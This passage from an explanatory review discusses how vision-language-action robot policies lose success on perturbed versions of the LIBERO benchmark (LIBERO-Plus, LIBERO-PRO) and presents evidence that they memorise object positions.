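Most robot policies have far less varied training than this, and the usual tests do not reveal it. In the standard version of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the camera-view tests, the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. This makes it close to an in-distribution test, and many policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

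In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed these scenes in seven ways and tested ten published policies. The table gives success rates for six of the policies under four of the changes, and the last row gives the average over all ten.

| Policy | Original scenes | New camera position | New lighting | New background | Objects added or moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
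| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| Pi0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Pi0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 28.5% | 61.0% | 67.5% | 60.9% |

Moving the camera lowered success the most on average and changing the background lowered it the least, as on the real robot in 2023. Starting the arm in a different pose was nearly as harmful as moving the camera, with an average success rate of 30.5%. But individual policies vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Pi0-FAST did worse than Pi0 in the original scenes but succeeded four times as often as Pi0 with a new camera position.

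A camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the resistance. It moves with the arm, so its view of the object changes little when someone moves the outside camera. Under new camera positions, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points with the wrist camera and 78.5 without it. The wrist view also helps under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. With both views black, success was close to zero.

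### Memorised scenes

These policies did well with new backgrounds and distractors, possibly without recognising the target object. Fei and colleagues tested extra objects and moved objects separately. For five of the policies, extra objects reduced success only slightly, while moving the target object reduced it much more. The team concludes that the policies had learned where the object usually is.

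Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found more direct signs of memorization. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they took the bottle away, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, the arm grasped that instead. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

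These are single examples, but measured results show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, Pi0 and Pi0.5, and success rates fell sharply when they moved the objects or altered the task. In one group of tasks with moved objects, Pi0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none. As the team moved an object further from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and Pi0 fell to zero at about half the distance Pi0.5 could tolerate.

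A policy that fails after a move might see the object correctly but lack the movement to reach it, so failure does not always mean that the policy has memorised the place. The empty-handed grasp is harder to explain this way, because the camera showed no bottle. A recording of the movement is more informative than the success rate, because it shows whether the arm went to the old place or headed for the new one and missed.

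The LIBERO demonstrations make memorising easy because they show each object in almost the same place. Lin and colleagues told their demonstrators to start the gripper in a different pose each time and to put the objects anywhere within the robot's reach, which makes a memorised movement useless. Their policies worked in new rooms, although the robots and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The collapse on LIBERO-PRO is therefore good evidence that narrow demonstrations produce memorised movements, but weaker evidence about what the same policies could learn from more varied demonstrations.

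Newer policies lose much less on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total of 84.6% for Pi0.5 across the seven kinds of change, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Pi0.5 learned from many homes before it was adapted to LIBERO, which may have helped, but it also differs from the older policies in other ways. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, compared with 98.2% in the original scenes. The policy reached 94.1% with new backgrounds and 96.2% with new starting poses for the arm. According to the paper, however, the method alone does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the objects.

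A high overall score can hide such a weakness. If the seven kinds of change counted equally, a policy that failed every test with a new camera position but passed 95% of the others would still score about 81%.
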